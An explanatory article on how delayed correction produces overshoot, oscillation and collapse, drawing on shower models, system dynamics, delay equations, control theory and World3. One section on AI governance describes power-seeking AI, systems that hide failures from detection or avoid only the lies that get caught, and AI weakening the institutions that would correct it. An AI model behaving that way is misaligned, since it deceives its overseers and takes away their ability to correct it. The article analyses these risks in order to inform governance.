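# Overshoot and oscillation from delayed feedback in models of technology governance

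## Growth, limits and late correction

Overshoot and oscillation appear when a correction arrives late. A system overshoots when it passes a limit before the correction takes effect. It oscillates when corrections carry it back and forth across its target. Fisheries, factories, national economies and people adjusting a shower sometimes behave this way. Researchers who model technology governance use the same ideas to study what happens when laws, treaties or safety standards lag behind the technology they cover.

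According to this research, a slow responder should start early because the problem will keep growing before the response takes effect. It should also act gently, because a forceful correction based on old information can do more harm than the original problem. These lessons conflict, and how much weight each deserves depends on the system, especially on whether the problem grows by itself and whether passing the limit does lasting damage.

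### A shower with a long pipe

*The shower equation* (Chris Budd, 2021) describes a bather whose shower is too cold. The bather turns up the heat, but the hot water is still in the pipes, so nothing changes and the bather turns it up again. Then all of that heat arrives at once. The bather turns it down, feels no relief, turns it down further and ends up cold.

The heat setting of the tap is a stock, a quantity that accumulates, because every turn adds to the turns before it. The turning is a flow, the rate at which something fills or drains a stock. More literally, the water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water running in through the tap and out through the drain are its flows. Stocks change only through their flows. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a paper on simulation in animal nutrition, attributes the inertia of many systems to this fact, since an intervention can change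 a flow at once but the stock follows only gradually.

Together the bather and the tap form a correcting loop, a chain of causes that pushes a quantity back towards a target or limit. In a reinforcing loop, by contrast, growth produces more growth, as when savings earn interest or each person infected in an epidemic infects others. The shower has no reinforcing loop, so if the bather does nothing, the water stays too cold but gets no colder.

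Suppose the water starts 10 degrees too cold. Every 10 seconds the bather turns the heat up by a fixed amount if the water feels cold, turns it down by the same amount if it feels hot, and leaves it alone if it feels right.

| Time for water to arrive | Size of each turn | Water first feels right after | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 degrees | 40 seconds | Endless swings, up to 10 degrees too hot and too cold |
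| 30 seconds | 2 degrees | 70 seconds | Endless swings, up to 4 degrees too hot and too cold |
| 10 seconds | 5 degrees | 20 seconds | The water stays right |

With the long pipe and the large turns, the bather has already added 15 degrees when the effect of the first turn arrives. The water still feels cold, so the bather adds 5 more, for a total of 20 degrees when only 10 were needed. Smaller turns shrink the overshoot but leave the bather in the cold for another half a minute. A shorter pipe removes the swing without that extra wait.

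The delay, τ, is the time between a change in a quantity and the effect of the response to it. The response strength, b, which engineers call gain, is how much correction a given deviation produces per unit of time. In Budd's model, the bather responds in proportion to the discomfort. Budd finds that a short enough delay produces no swings, a longer one produces swings that die away, and an even longer one produces swings that grow.

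A bather who knew about the delay in the pipe could add 10 degrees and wait. Donella Meadows makes the same point about a shop in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). Feedback can affect only future behaviour, so a manager who orders just enough to fill today's gap, without allowing for what will sell before the delivery arrives, will always be short of stock.

System dynamics, the field that studies such loops with computer models, began with a similar problem in factories. Jay Forrester was an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had spent the Second World War developing servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to steer radar antennae and gun mounts. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new school of management. As he recounts in *The beginning of system dynamics*, people from General Electric were puzzled that their household appliance factories could run three or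 four shifts at one time and lay off half the workforce a few years later. Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then used pencil and paper to calculate inventories, employees and orders week by week. He found that employment could swing even if incoming orders never changed, so the business cycle need not be the cause. Forrester's diagnosis, as Hayes (2012) summarizes it in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, was that managers had responded "too late or too vigorously". Forrester went on to model cities and then, from 1970, the whole world.

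### What a delay consists of

The delay in the shower comes entirely from the plumbing, but much of the delay in public affairs comes from people. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) reproduces a passage in which the economist Milton Friedman counted three lags in economic policy: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. When many parties share a problem, it helps to split the second lag in two, because people can recognise a problem for years before they accept a common plan, and can accept a plan well before anyone passes the law or signs the treaty. The delay then has four parts: noticing, agreeing, deciding and taking effect.

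The history of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily chemicals used mainly to cool electrical equipment, shows all four delays, as Donella Meadows, Jorgen Randers and Dennis Meadows (2004) recount in *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*. Industry began producing PCBs in 1929. In 1966 the Danish researcher Soren Jensen, who was looking for the pesticide DDT, reported that PCBs had also spread widely through the environment. Noticing the problem had taken 37 years and happened partly by luck. Agreeing and deciding went faster, and many countries banned the chemicals from the 1970s onwards. But a ban stops new production without removing the PCBs that already exist. By a 1989 estimate, 30 percent of all the PCBs ever made had already escaped into the environment. Most of that was in soils, rivers and lakes, and would keep moving into living creatures for decades. Much of the other 70 percent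 was still in old equipment.

The longest delay can be the wait for a correction to take effect, even when the earlier steps have gone well. The Netherlands banned a contaminated soil disinfectant in 1990, and researchers calculated a year later that the contaminant's concentration in groundwater would not peak until 2020.

The four parts add up to a single τ, but they call for different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a problem. If the parties settle in advance on a trigger, the observed level at which a response begins, they can do much of the agreeing and deciding before the problem arrives. The time a measure needs to take effect is often beyond anyone's control. As Donella Meadows writes in *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), "Things take as long as they take." Nobody can do much about the growth rate of a forest or the construction time of a power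 plant, so she thinks slowing the change is usually easier than speeding up the response.

### Four ways growth can meet a limit

Meadows and colleagues ask what happens when a growing population approaches its carrying capacity, the level its environment can support. They distinguish four behaviours.

Growth can continue without interruption as long as the limit is far away or rising faster than the population. It can also level off smoothly below the limit, in the S-shaped curve that ecologists call logistic, but only if the population gets prompt, accurate signals of where the limit lies and responds to them promptly and accurately.

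If the signals or the response come late, the population overshoots, and what happens next depends on how the excess affects the limit. Where the environment suffers little damage or repairs itself quickly, the result is overshoot and oscillation, in which the population falls back below the limit, rises past it again, and usually settles after a series of shrinking swings. Sawmill owners in New England several times built more mills than the region's forests could supply. Each time, they ran out of timber, closed mills, and waited decades for the trees to grow back before overbuilding again. Nothing in the account indicates that the later rounds were milder, so the oscillation may have been sustained rather than damped. On the Norwegian coast, during at least one such cycle, the government bought fishing boats and retired them until the fish recovered.

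In the remaining behaviour, overshoot and collapse, the excess damages the limit itself, so the system falls to a lower level than it could have kept. Meadows and colleagues attribute the difference to erosion loops, reinforcing loops that are inactive in normal times and lower the limit once the system exceeds it. Their plainest example is overgrazed land, where less grass leads to less soil, which reduces the grass further.

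The choice between early action and gentle action depends heavily on whether overshoot leads to oscillation or collapse. Mill owners who misjudge a forest's limits can try again after some hard decades, but herders whose range has turned to desert have no second chance, even if they then act gently.

### The three causes of overshoot

According to Meadows and colleagues, overshoot has the same three causes at every scale: growth or rapid change, a limit beyond which the system cannot safely go, and a delay or mistake in the perceptions and responses that should keep the system within that limit. They call the three together "necessary and sufficient to produce an overshoot".

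Their illustration is a driver approaching a red light. Normally the driver sees the light, brakes and stops in time. If the windscreen fogs up and a passenger has to call out where the light is, the short delay can make the car overshoot it. The car can also overshoot if the passenger lies, the road is icy, or the brakes take two minutes to work.

The claim that all three causes are necessary holds up well, but partly because they are defined so broadly. The listed sources of delay and error include faulty data, slow reflexes, quarrelling bureaucracies, false theories and momentum, so almost anything that keeps a system from stopping at its limit would qualify.

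The three causes make overshoot possible, but "sufficient" is too strong. The shower with the ten-second pipe has change, a target and a delay, and it never overshoots. Meadows and colleagues concede this in their own story, where the driver with the fogged windscreen runs the light "unless you slowed down to accommodate the delay". Elsewhere in the book they write that a system can cope with delays as long as it is not moving too fast to receive the signals and respond. Whether overshoot happens, and how far it goes, depends on how long the delay is compared with the pace of growth and the distance left to the limit.

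If a quantity doubles every year, and a response triggered when it reaches its limit stops all growth one year later, the quantity ends up at twice the limit. If it doubles only every four years, the same delay carries it about 19 percent past the limit. With yearly doubling, triggering the response at half the limit stops growth exactly at the limit.

There are at least three ways to avoid the overshoot: shorten the delay, set the trigger lower, or slow the growth. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, Donella Meadows favours slower growth, which she compares to easing off when a car is going too fast rather than calling for more responsive brakes. Slower growth also gives every correcting loop in the system more time to work, including loops that nobody has thought to strengthen. The drawback is losing whatever good the growth was doing, which may be considerable for a useful technology.

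### Correcting AI failures in time

In AI, the growing quantity is capability, and its growth is a reinforcing loop to the extent that AI systems help build their successors. The limit is safety capacity, the level of AI capability that society can handle safely at a given time. Research, regulation and experience can raise this limit. The capability gap is capability minus safety capacity, and overshoot means that the gap has become positive.

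Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a possible correcting loop for AI systems that try to gain or keep power in ways their makers did not intend. He expects people to catch and stop many such attempts. For example, a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. After high-impact incidents, he also expects wider corrections, such as product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards and international agreements. Failures that are frightening enough might even lead to large-scale bans that would have seemed out of the question before.

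As precedents for restraint, Carlsmith notes that countries have held back from human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. He also cites the decline of nuclear power in countries like the United States after several well-known accidents, and thinks this retreat plausibly did more harm than good. If he is right, society corrected its course in response to the accidents but ended up worse off, which is the danger that the advice to act gently is meant to avoid.

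He believes that corrections like these could well be enough to avert catastrophe, particularly if capabilities grow gradually. Rapid growth is one of the main reasons they could fail. When weak systems misbehave, they provide what he calls warning shots, which are evidence of a problem while it is still easy to contain. If highly capable systems follow soon after, people have less time to learn from the early failures and put measures in place, and must do so amid greater general upheaval. As a heavily simplified example, suppose a single number could measure capability. If it doubled every two years, then by the time a two-year response was complete, systems would be twice as capable as the ones that prompted it. If it doubled every six months, they would be sixteen times as capable.

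Gradual growth does not guarantee timely correction either. More capable systems are better at predicting which behaviour people will detect, so visible failures could become rarer as the stakes rise, and people could take longer to notice problems. The response can also fail to fix the problem. For example, training that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. People also do not always act on problems they know about, and Carlsmith gives climate change as an example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at high levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He grants that the comparison is imperfect because harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. Some decisions, such as recalling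 a product, also take much less time than agreeing on a climate treaty.

All of this assumes that people can still correct failures after they occur. The outcome Carlsmith fears most, a permanent loss of human control, could not be corrected. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. He lists several ways an AI system might gain power, including weakening the institutions that would respond to it. That would create an erosion loop, in which overshoot reduces safety capacity itself. His account gives good reason to think that faster growth makes late correction more dangerous. But he does not estimate how long noticing, agreeing, deciding and taking effect would take, or how quickly safety capacity can rise, so his account does not establish how much delay would be too much.

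## How much delay a correcting loop can bear

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, can give the exact delay a loop can bear if the loop is simple enough to write as an equation. The limit depends on the delay multiplied by a rate, either the strength of the response or the speed of growth. A loop that corrects 2 percent of a deviation each year can bear a ten-year delay, but a one-second delay is enough to make a balanced broomstick fall.

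### Correction without growth

The simplest loop contains only a deviation and a late correction, as in the shower:

x'(t) = −b·x(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the deviation from the target at time t, such as how many degrees too hot the water is, and x'(t) is how fast that deviation is changing. The delay is τ, so x(t−τ) is the deviation at time τ earlier, and b is the response strength. If b is 0.5 per minute, water that was 10 degrees too hot one delay ago is now cooling by 5 degrees per minute.

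The behaviour depends only on the product bτ. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the value at which swings begin, and *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) derives the value at which they stop dying away.

| bτ | What happens after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Below 1/e (0.37) | The deviation shrinks smoothly to zero |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (1.57) | It swings around zero, and the swings shrink. At bτ = 1, each swing is about 47 percent as large as the one before |
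| Above π/2 | The swings grow. At bτ = 2, each is about 38 percent larger than the one before |

The lower threshold can be found by testing whether the equation allows a smooth decline, x(t) = e^(−st), where s is the rate of decline. Substituting this into the equation gives b = s·e^(−sτ), whose right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ) at s = 1/τ. If b is any larger, no smooth decline fits the equation, so the deviation must oscillate. Up to this threshold, bτ = 1/e, a stronger response brings the deviation down faster, but beyond it, a stronger response reaches the target sooner and takes longer to settle there.

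At the upper threshold the swings neither shrink nor grow, so try a steady oscillation, x(t) = cos(ωt), which repeats every 2π/ω. The left side of the equation becomes −ω·sin(ωt). The right side becomes −b·cos(ωt − ωτ), which expands to

−b·cos(ωτ)·cos(ωt) − b·sin(ωτ)·sin(ωt)

The left side has no cos(ωt) term, so cos(ωτ) must be zero. This first happens at ωτ = π/2, where sin(ωτ) = 1. Matching the remaining terms gives ω = b, so the boundary is bτ = π/2 and the period there is 2π/ω = 4τ. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) uses the same steps to find the critical delay of a simulated regulator.

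Because the period is 4τ, the correction runs a quarter of a cycle late. As the water passes through the right temperature, the correction still reflects the last peak, so it is at full force and pushes the water past the target. By the time the correction has fallen to zero, the water is at the opposite extreme, as far from the target as it was at the last peak. A loop near this boundary with a two-year delay would complete a full cycle about every eight years.

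Because the response strength b and the delay τ enter only as a product, halving either one protects equally well against swings. A gentle enough response will avoid swings however long the delay. This is the strongest argument for acting gently, and it depends on nothing in the equation growing while the correction is on its way.

### Growth that slows too late

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed an equation for a population that responds late to crowding. Ruan explains it with the water flea *Daphnia*. The size of a clutch depends on the food available when the eggs form, and by the time they hatch, the young of other fleas may have taken up the remaining room. In an extreme case the population reaches its limit well before reproduction stops. The equation is

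x'(t) = r·x(t)·[1 − x(t−τ)/K]

Here x is the population, K is its carrying capacity, and r is its growth rate without crowding. The bracketed term is close to 1 if the population was tiny one delay ago, zero if it was at K, and negative if it was above K. Without a delay, the equation produces the smooth S-shaped curve.

Close to the limit, Hutchinson's equation turns into pure delayed correction. Write the population as K + X, where X is a small deviation. The equation becomes

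X'(t) = −r·X(t−τ) − (r/K)·X(t)·X(t−τ)

The last term is the product of two small numbers, so it is negligible. Dropping it leaves the earlier equation with r in place of b, so swings begin at rτ = 1/e and stop dying away at rτ = π/2. These thresholds correspond to delays of about 0.53 and 2.27 times the time the uncrowded population takes to double. In simulations with r = 0.15, Ruan finds that the population settles with a delay of 8 (rτ = 1.2) but swings indefinitely with a delay of 11 (rτ = 1.65).

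In this loop, the growth rate also determines how strongly a given amount of crowding pushes the population back, so the correction cannot be weakened without also slowing growth. Only slower growth or a shorter delay can reduce the oscillation.

When rτ exceeds π/2, the swings grow at first but remain bounded. The population can never fall below zero because its rate of decline is proportional to its size. After passing K, it keeps growing for exactly one delay, because the growth rate depends on the population one delay earlier, which was still below K. The per-capita growth rate cannot exceed r during that time, so the peak cannot exceed K·e^(rτ). At the π/2 threshold this ceiling is 4.8 times K, though actual peaks are lower because crowding already slows growth.

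Bounded swings can still be severe. At rτ = 2, a delay of just under three doubling times, numerical solutions settle into a cycle whose peaks are roughly forty times as high as its troughs. A real population might not survive such a trough. Because the equation keeps K fixed however far the population overshoots, it has no erosion loop and cannot produce overshoot and collapse.

The calculation near K shows that small deviations die away, but not whether a large shock could start a lasting cycle. In 1955 the mathematician E. M. Wright proved that every positive starting population returns to the limit if rτ is at most 1.5, and he conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. Closing that gap of 0.07 took six decades. According to *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025), work to which Neumaier contributed extended the result to 1.5706, and *A proof of Wright's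 conjecture* (2017) covered the rest. If a population failed to return, there would have to be a repeating cycle that crosses K at intervals longer than the delay, and the proof rules out any such cycle up to π/2. In this model, then, even a very large overshoot corrects itself if rτ is below π/2.

Real populations fit the equation less well. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies in a laboratory for nearly two years and saw their numbers rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. According to Ruan, fitting Hutchinson's equation to a 40-day cycle implies a delay of about 9 days, but the real delay was about 15. Gurney and colleagues got the right delay in 1980 with a model that delays births but not deaths. Estimating a delay from the length of a cycle is therefore unreliable unless the rest of the model is right.

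### Growth against removal

Some responses leave the growth rate alone and remove part of what has grown. Suppose a crew clears an invasive weed, and its ordinary work just balances the weed's growth at some tolerable level. If the weed rises above that level, the crew does extra clearing, but in proportion to an old survey:

x'(t) = a·x(t) − b·x(t−τ)

Here x is the excess over the tolerable level, a is the rate at which the excess grows on its own, and b is the extra clearing per unit of excess in the survey. Growth depends on the weeds present now, while removal depends on the weeds present a time τ earlier.

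In 1950 the mathematician N. D. Hayes published the exact conditions under which such an excess dies away. *Delay equations in biology* states his theorem, and Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, proves it in another way, through the delay at which stability first fails. Applied to this equation, the theorem sets three conditions:

- aτ must be below 1.
- b must be greater than a.
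- b must be less than √(a² + ω²), where ω is the smallest positive solution of tan(ωτ) = ω/a.

The upper limit on b comes from again trying a steady oscillation, x(t) = cos(ωt). Matching terms gives b·cos(ωτ) = a and b·sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding these equations gives b² = a² + ω², and dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, which determines ω. When aτ = 0.5, ωτ is about 1.17, so b must lie between a and about 2.54a. *Delay differential equations for the spatially-resolved simulation of epidemics* (2021) works through a case inside this range, with a delay of 1, a growth rate of 0.5 and a removal rate twice that.

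The range narrows as the delay lengthens:

| Delay, in doubling times | aτ | b must be above | b must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.25 | a | 5.66a |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | a | 2.54a |
| 1.08 | 0.75 | a | 1.51a |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | a | 1.17a |
| 1.44 or more | 1 or more | No value works | No value works |

The condition that aτ be below 1 is the least obvious of the three. Suppose b is only slightly greater than a, so that the excess changes slowly. Then the old reading is roughly the present excess minus the change since, or x(t) − τ·x'(t). Substituting this into the equation gives

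(1 − bτ)·x'(t) ≈ −(b − a)·x(t)

When b is close to a, the left-hand bracket is positive if aτ is below 1, and the excess shrinks. If aτ is above 1, the bracket is negative and the excess grows, because it increases so much during the delay that the removal never catches up. A much stronger response only replaces this steady growth with growing swings.

A quantity that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a, so the limit on the delay is 1.44 doubling times. A response weaker than the growth fails at any delay, unlike in the shower, where a weak response is always safe. A response that is too strong causes swings. If the delay is longer than 1.44 doubling times, no response proportional to the old level will work, and the only remedies are to shorten the delay, slow the growth or use better information.

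### Limited capacity and thin margins

The equation also assumes that the crew can clear any amount. Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein examined the practical limits of control in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture to control engineers, later published as Stein (2003). It sets out three facts about systems that run away when left alone: they are measurably harder to control than others, they depend on a controller that keeps working, and even with a good controller they are stable only "locally", meaning that a large enough disturbance can still push them beyond what the controller can correct.

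If the excess weed grows at a rate a and the crew can do at most M of extra clearing per year, the largest excess it can hold steady is M/a, where growth equals the most it can remove. Any larger excess will keep growing despite the clearing. Because the excess also grows during the delay τ before clearing begins, the crew has to act on a reading below (M/a)·e^(−aτ). That threshold is half of M/a for a delay of one doubling time and a quarter for two. The case for an early trigger is therefore strongest where growth is fast and the capacity to respond is limited. Acting gently at first and harder later can fail, because the effort needed later may exceed what anyone can deliver.

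Stein explains the difficulty with a result from the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback weakens the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and strengthens it at others. If neither the system nor its controller can react infinitely fast, as is usually assumed, the two effects balance exactly on a logarithmic scale for a system that is stable by itself. For a system that runs away, the strengthening always outweighs the weakening, by an amount proportional to the growth rate. Stein calls this conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can move between frequencies but not remove.

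Stein's example is balancing a broomstick on a hand. A long stick is easy to balance, a short one is harder, and a very short one is impossible. Shorter sticks fall faster, and a person can react usefully only to movements of up to about two cycles per second. Stein calculates that the unavoidable amplification of disturbances rises dramatically for sticks shorter than a foot and a half. At that length, in his simplified model with all the weight at the end, the tilt doubles about every 0.15 seconds.

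A loop that is only just stable is also of little use, since a small error in estimating a, b or τ can make it unstable. Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook chapter *Frequency Domain Design* derives a stricter limit that leaves some margin for such errors. For a growing system, the growth rate times the delay should stay below about 0.3, which means a delay of less than about 0.43 doubling times. That is less than a third of the theoretical limit for a response to the old level.

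### Fixed and spread-out delays

So far τ has been a fixed delay, in which nothing happens for a while and then the whole effect arrives at once. Many delays are more gradual. An agency might keep a working estimate of a problem and close part of the gap between the estimate and reality each month. New information then affects the estimate immediately but takes time to have its full effect. Engineers call this a smoothing stage, and several in a row can represent an estimate that feeds a plan, which feeds a budget.

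How much delay a loop can bear depends heavily on the delay's shape. In pure delayed correction, the same total delay τ can instead be divided equally among n smoothing stages. Ruan works out the one- and two-stage cases for Hutchinson's equation, which behaves the same way near its limit, and gives the general form from which the other cases follow.

| Form of the delay | Swings stop dying away at bτ = |
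|---|---|
| 1 smoothing stage | Never |
| 2 stages | 4.00 |
| 3 stages | 2.67 |
| 4 stages | 2.27 |
| 10 stages | 1.79 |
| Fixed delay | 1.57 |

As before, a steady oscillation needs a correction that runs a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, late. With n equal stages, each must contribute an angle θ = 90°/n. But a stage that delays a swing by θ also multiplies its size by cos θ, so b has to be larger to compensate. The boundary is bτ = n·tan θ/(cos θ)ⁿ. For two stages, θ is 45 degrees, and each stage cuts the swing to 71 percent, which leaves half of it after both. A single stage can't sustain a steady oscillation because its lag never reaches 90 degrees. It only approaches that angle for very rapid swings, which the stage smooths out almost entirely.

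A single stage can still cause overshoot, with damped swings beginning at bτ = 0.25, below the 0.37 for a fixed delay, but it cannot sustain the swings. A modeller who represents a slow institution with one smoothing stage, and includes nothing else in the loop that delays or accumulates, has therefore ruled out lasting oscillation before running the model. A statute that takes effect on a set date is closer to a fixed delay, while gradual adoption by many firms or countries is closer to a chain of stages.

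If only the average delay is known, Ruan's rule is that the swings die away as long as the average delay times the response strength is below 1, whatever the shape of the delay distribution. A partly immediate response helps even more. In a version of Hutchinson's equation where crowding acts partly at once and partly after a delay, the population settles however long the delay is, provided the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) finds that the shape of the delay distribution matters only if the delayed correction outweighs the immediate effects. This supports using modest measures that work at once, even if the main response has to come later.

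Spreading out the delay helps a growing system less. Using one smoothing stage in the removal equation removes the upper limit on b, so a strong response no longer causes growing swings. But aτ must still be below 1, because smoothing does not make the reading more recent.

### Acting on trends

A responder who knows that a reading is old can also look at which way it was moving. In the removal equation this means replacing the old level with

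x(t−τ) + h·x'(t−τ)

which extends the old trend in a straight line, h units of time ahead. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, compares such rules for a growing system. A response to the level alone requires aτ below 1, and adding a response to the accumulated past deviation leaves that limit in place. Adding the trend raises it to 2, or 2.89 doubling times.

If b is 10 percent above a and the look-ahead h is 0.8/a, Mirkin's formula allows delays up to aτ = 1.48, which no response to the level alone could handle. But h has an upper limit. A sudden change in the trend causes an opposite change b·h times as large one delay later, so these jolts never die out if b·h is 1 or more. Since b must exceed a, h must stay below 1/a. The rule approaches the limit of aτ = 2 only as b falls towards a and h rises towards 1/a, where no margin for error remains.

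More elaborate rules face the same limit when the delay is uncertain. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) consider every linear rule whose settings stay fixed over time. If one rule must work for any delay from zero up to some maximum, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a. They construct a rule that gets arbitrarily close to this limit, but warn that it may tolerate other errors poorly and do not intend it for practical use. Trends are also calculated from differences between readings, so noise that hardly affects the level can obscure the trend.

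### Acting on forecasts

If the delay is known, a forecast can do better than a straight line. Let u(t) be the correction that someone orders at time t and that takes effect τ later, so that x'(t) = a·x(t) − u(t−τ). Everything that will act on the system over the next τ is already on its way, apart from new disturbances. The excess at the moment when today's order takes effect will therefore be

x(t+τ) = e^(aτ)·x(t) − (the effect of all corrections already ordered)

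The forecast counts each earlier order along with the growth it will have prevented by then. If the responder sets u(t) to b times this forecast, the equation becomes x'(t) = (a − b)·x(t) once the first order has taken effect. This equation has no delay in it, so any b greater than a will work. A bather who allows for the hot water already in the pipe is doing the same thing less precisely. Mirkin traces the idea to work in the late 1960s and shows that, with a perfect model, it removes the limit on aτ.

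In 1957 Otto Smith proposed a controller that runs a model of the system alongside the real one and uses it to cancel the delay. This works for systems that settle by themselves, but Mirkin shows that it usually fails for unstable ones, because disturbances that the controller has not fully corrected keep growing. Later designs avoid this by forecasting only one delay ahead from the latest measurement.

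Even when a responder allows for the delay by forecasting, the forecast multiplies any error in the present reading by e^(aτ), where a is the problem's growth rate and τ is the delay. Suppose a problem doubles every year and corrections take three years to work. An excess of 10 today, with no corrections yet ordered, will be 80 when the first correction takes effect, and an error of 1 in today's reading will become an error of 8. Now suppose that corrections already ordered will remove 75 of the 80, leaving an excess of 5. A responder that read today's excess as 9 instead of 10 would forecast a shortfall of 3 and ease off when more correction was due. An error in the estimated growth rate also distorts the forecast. If the problem actually doubles in a little over 13 months rather than 12, the excess before corrections will be about 65, not 80.

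Åström and Murray show that when a system grows at rate a and feedback arrives after a delay τ, any linear controller that keeps the system stable must amplify measurement errors at some frequency by a factor of at least e^(aτ). This minimum is 2 for a delay of one doubling time and 8 for a delay of three. A responder who relies on forecasts therefore gains more from each improvement in measurement as the delay gets longer.

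The forecast also requires knowing τ, which is harder to determine for a legislature than for a length of pipe. If the delay might be anything from zero to some maximum, Middleton and Miller's bound of 2/a applies to predictors too, because they are also fixed linear rules. Middleton and Miller note that rules whose settings vary periodically can in principle tolerate any range of delays. For a fixed rule, though, learning how long measures take to work can help as much as forecasting the problem better.

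## World3 and the collapse of a simulated world

World3 is a computer model of the world's population and economy in which the limit can change, unlike in the equations above. Ordinary growth uses up part of it, and overshoot can damage the rest. Most of the assumptions its builders tried led to overshoot and collapse.

World3 grew out of a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about global problems. According to Hayes, Jay Forrester sketched a first version on the flight home, and his former student Dennis Meadows assembled the team that built the model. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues (1972) presented the results in *The Limits to Growth*, which sold 10 million copies. Updated versions in 1992 and 2004 made only small changes to the model.

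### Five sectors and their delays

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single place. Its five sectors are population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more equipment for new factories. Deaths reduce the population, and depreciation, the wearing out of buildings and machines, reduces the stock of capital.

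The other three sectors hold growth back. Farmland is limited, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As nonrenewable resources such as ores and fuels run down, more capital goes into finding and extracting what is left, so less remains for new factories.

Many of these effects take years to appear. The delays below come from the 1972 and 2004 books and from Hayes's account of the program.

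| Cause and effect | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Release of a pollutant and measurable harm to health | Up to 20 years for some carcinogens |
| Birth of a child and that child's first children | About 15 years |
| Rising income and a wish for smaller families | One or two generations |
| Better health services and longer lives | 20 years |
| A shortage of food or services and new capital in full operation to relieve it | Decades |

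The population's age structure adds another delay. After a period of high birth rates, many children have yet to become parents, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after average fertility drops below the replacement level of about two children per couple.

### The reference run

The best-known simulation, which the 1972 team called the standard run, assumes no major change in policy. In the 2004 update, *Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues renamed it "a reference point" because so many readers had given it more weight than the other runs.

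In the 2004 version, population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000, while industrial output grows almost thirtyfold. The simulated world of 2000 looks healthy, with more than 70 percent of its non-renewable resources still in the ground, enough for 60 years at that year's rate of use. By 2020 the remainder is enough for only 30 years. Twenty years of that drop are due to the passage of time, and the other ten are due to faster use. Between 2000 and 2020 people use nearly as much as in the whole previous century.

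The reversal starts in industry. Extraction takes a growing share of capital, and around 2020 investment in new factories falls below depreciation. Industry can't recover by spending less on mines and wells, because shortages of materials and fuel would then shrink it even faster. Farms suffer next, because they depend on industry for the fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation equipment that have made up for soil degraded by overuse. Population keeps rising for about another decade because of its age structure and because families are slow to change their habits. It peaks around 2030, then falls as hunger and poorer health care raise the death rate.

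The collapse is the least reliable part of the run. In World3, people's habits and priorities follow the same patterns during a collapse as during growth. The 1972 team thought this unlikely, and wrote that any validity the model has ends at the point where growth stops and collapse begins.

### How overshoot lowers the limit

Erosion loops turn oscillation into collapse. Meadows and colleagues trace one step by step on grazing land.

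Grasslands evolved with buffalo, antelope and other grazers. When animals eat the grass down, the remaining stems and roots draw more water and nutrients from the soil and send up new growth. This is a correcting loop, and predators, disease and seasonal migration keep the herds from overloading it. If herders remove the predators, block the migration or keep too many animals, the herd eats the grass down to the roots. The bare soil then blows or washes away, and grass and soil decline together until the range becomes a desert.

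A small calculation shows why the length of an overshoot matters so much here. Suppose a limit K loses 5 percent of the excess each year for as long as the load x is above it:

K'(t) = −0.05·(x − K)

If the load stays at 150 and the limit starts at 100, the limit falls to 86 after five years, 68 after ten and 14 after twenty. The decline speeds up because the same load exceeds the limit by more as the limit falls.

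World3 contains several erosion loops:

- Hungry people work the land harder and neglect the soil, which lowers later harvests.
- During a shortage, investment goes to the immediate problem instead of to maintaining factories, so output falls further.
- A weakening economy spends less on family planning, births rise, and there is less of every service per person.
- Heavy pollution damages the natural processes that break pollution down.

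Meadows and colleagues admit that they had little evidence for the last of these when they designed the model, but they have since found examples. Carbon monoxide, for instance, uses up the hydroxyl radicals that would otherwise destroy methane in the air. Erosion loops remain hard to measure because they appear only under stress, and they are hard to stop once they are obvious.

### Raising the limits

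The 1972 team tested whether more resources or better technology would prevent the collapse. The first change below takes effect in 1900 and the rest in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Depleted resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution |
| The same, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
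| The same, with doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| Pollution control and perfect birth control, without the doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded soil, depleted resources and pollution, before 2100 |

Doubling a resource adds little to how long it lasts when its use is growing. A supply that would last S years at today's rate lasts ln(1 + gS)/g years if use grows at rate g. The standard run starts with a 250-year supply at 1970 rates. If use grew by 4 percent a year, that supply would last 60 years, and twice as much would last 76.

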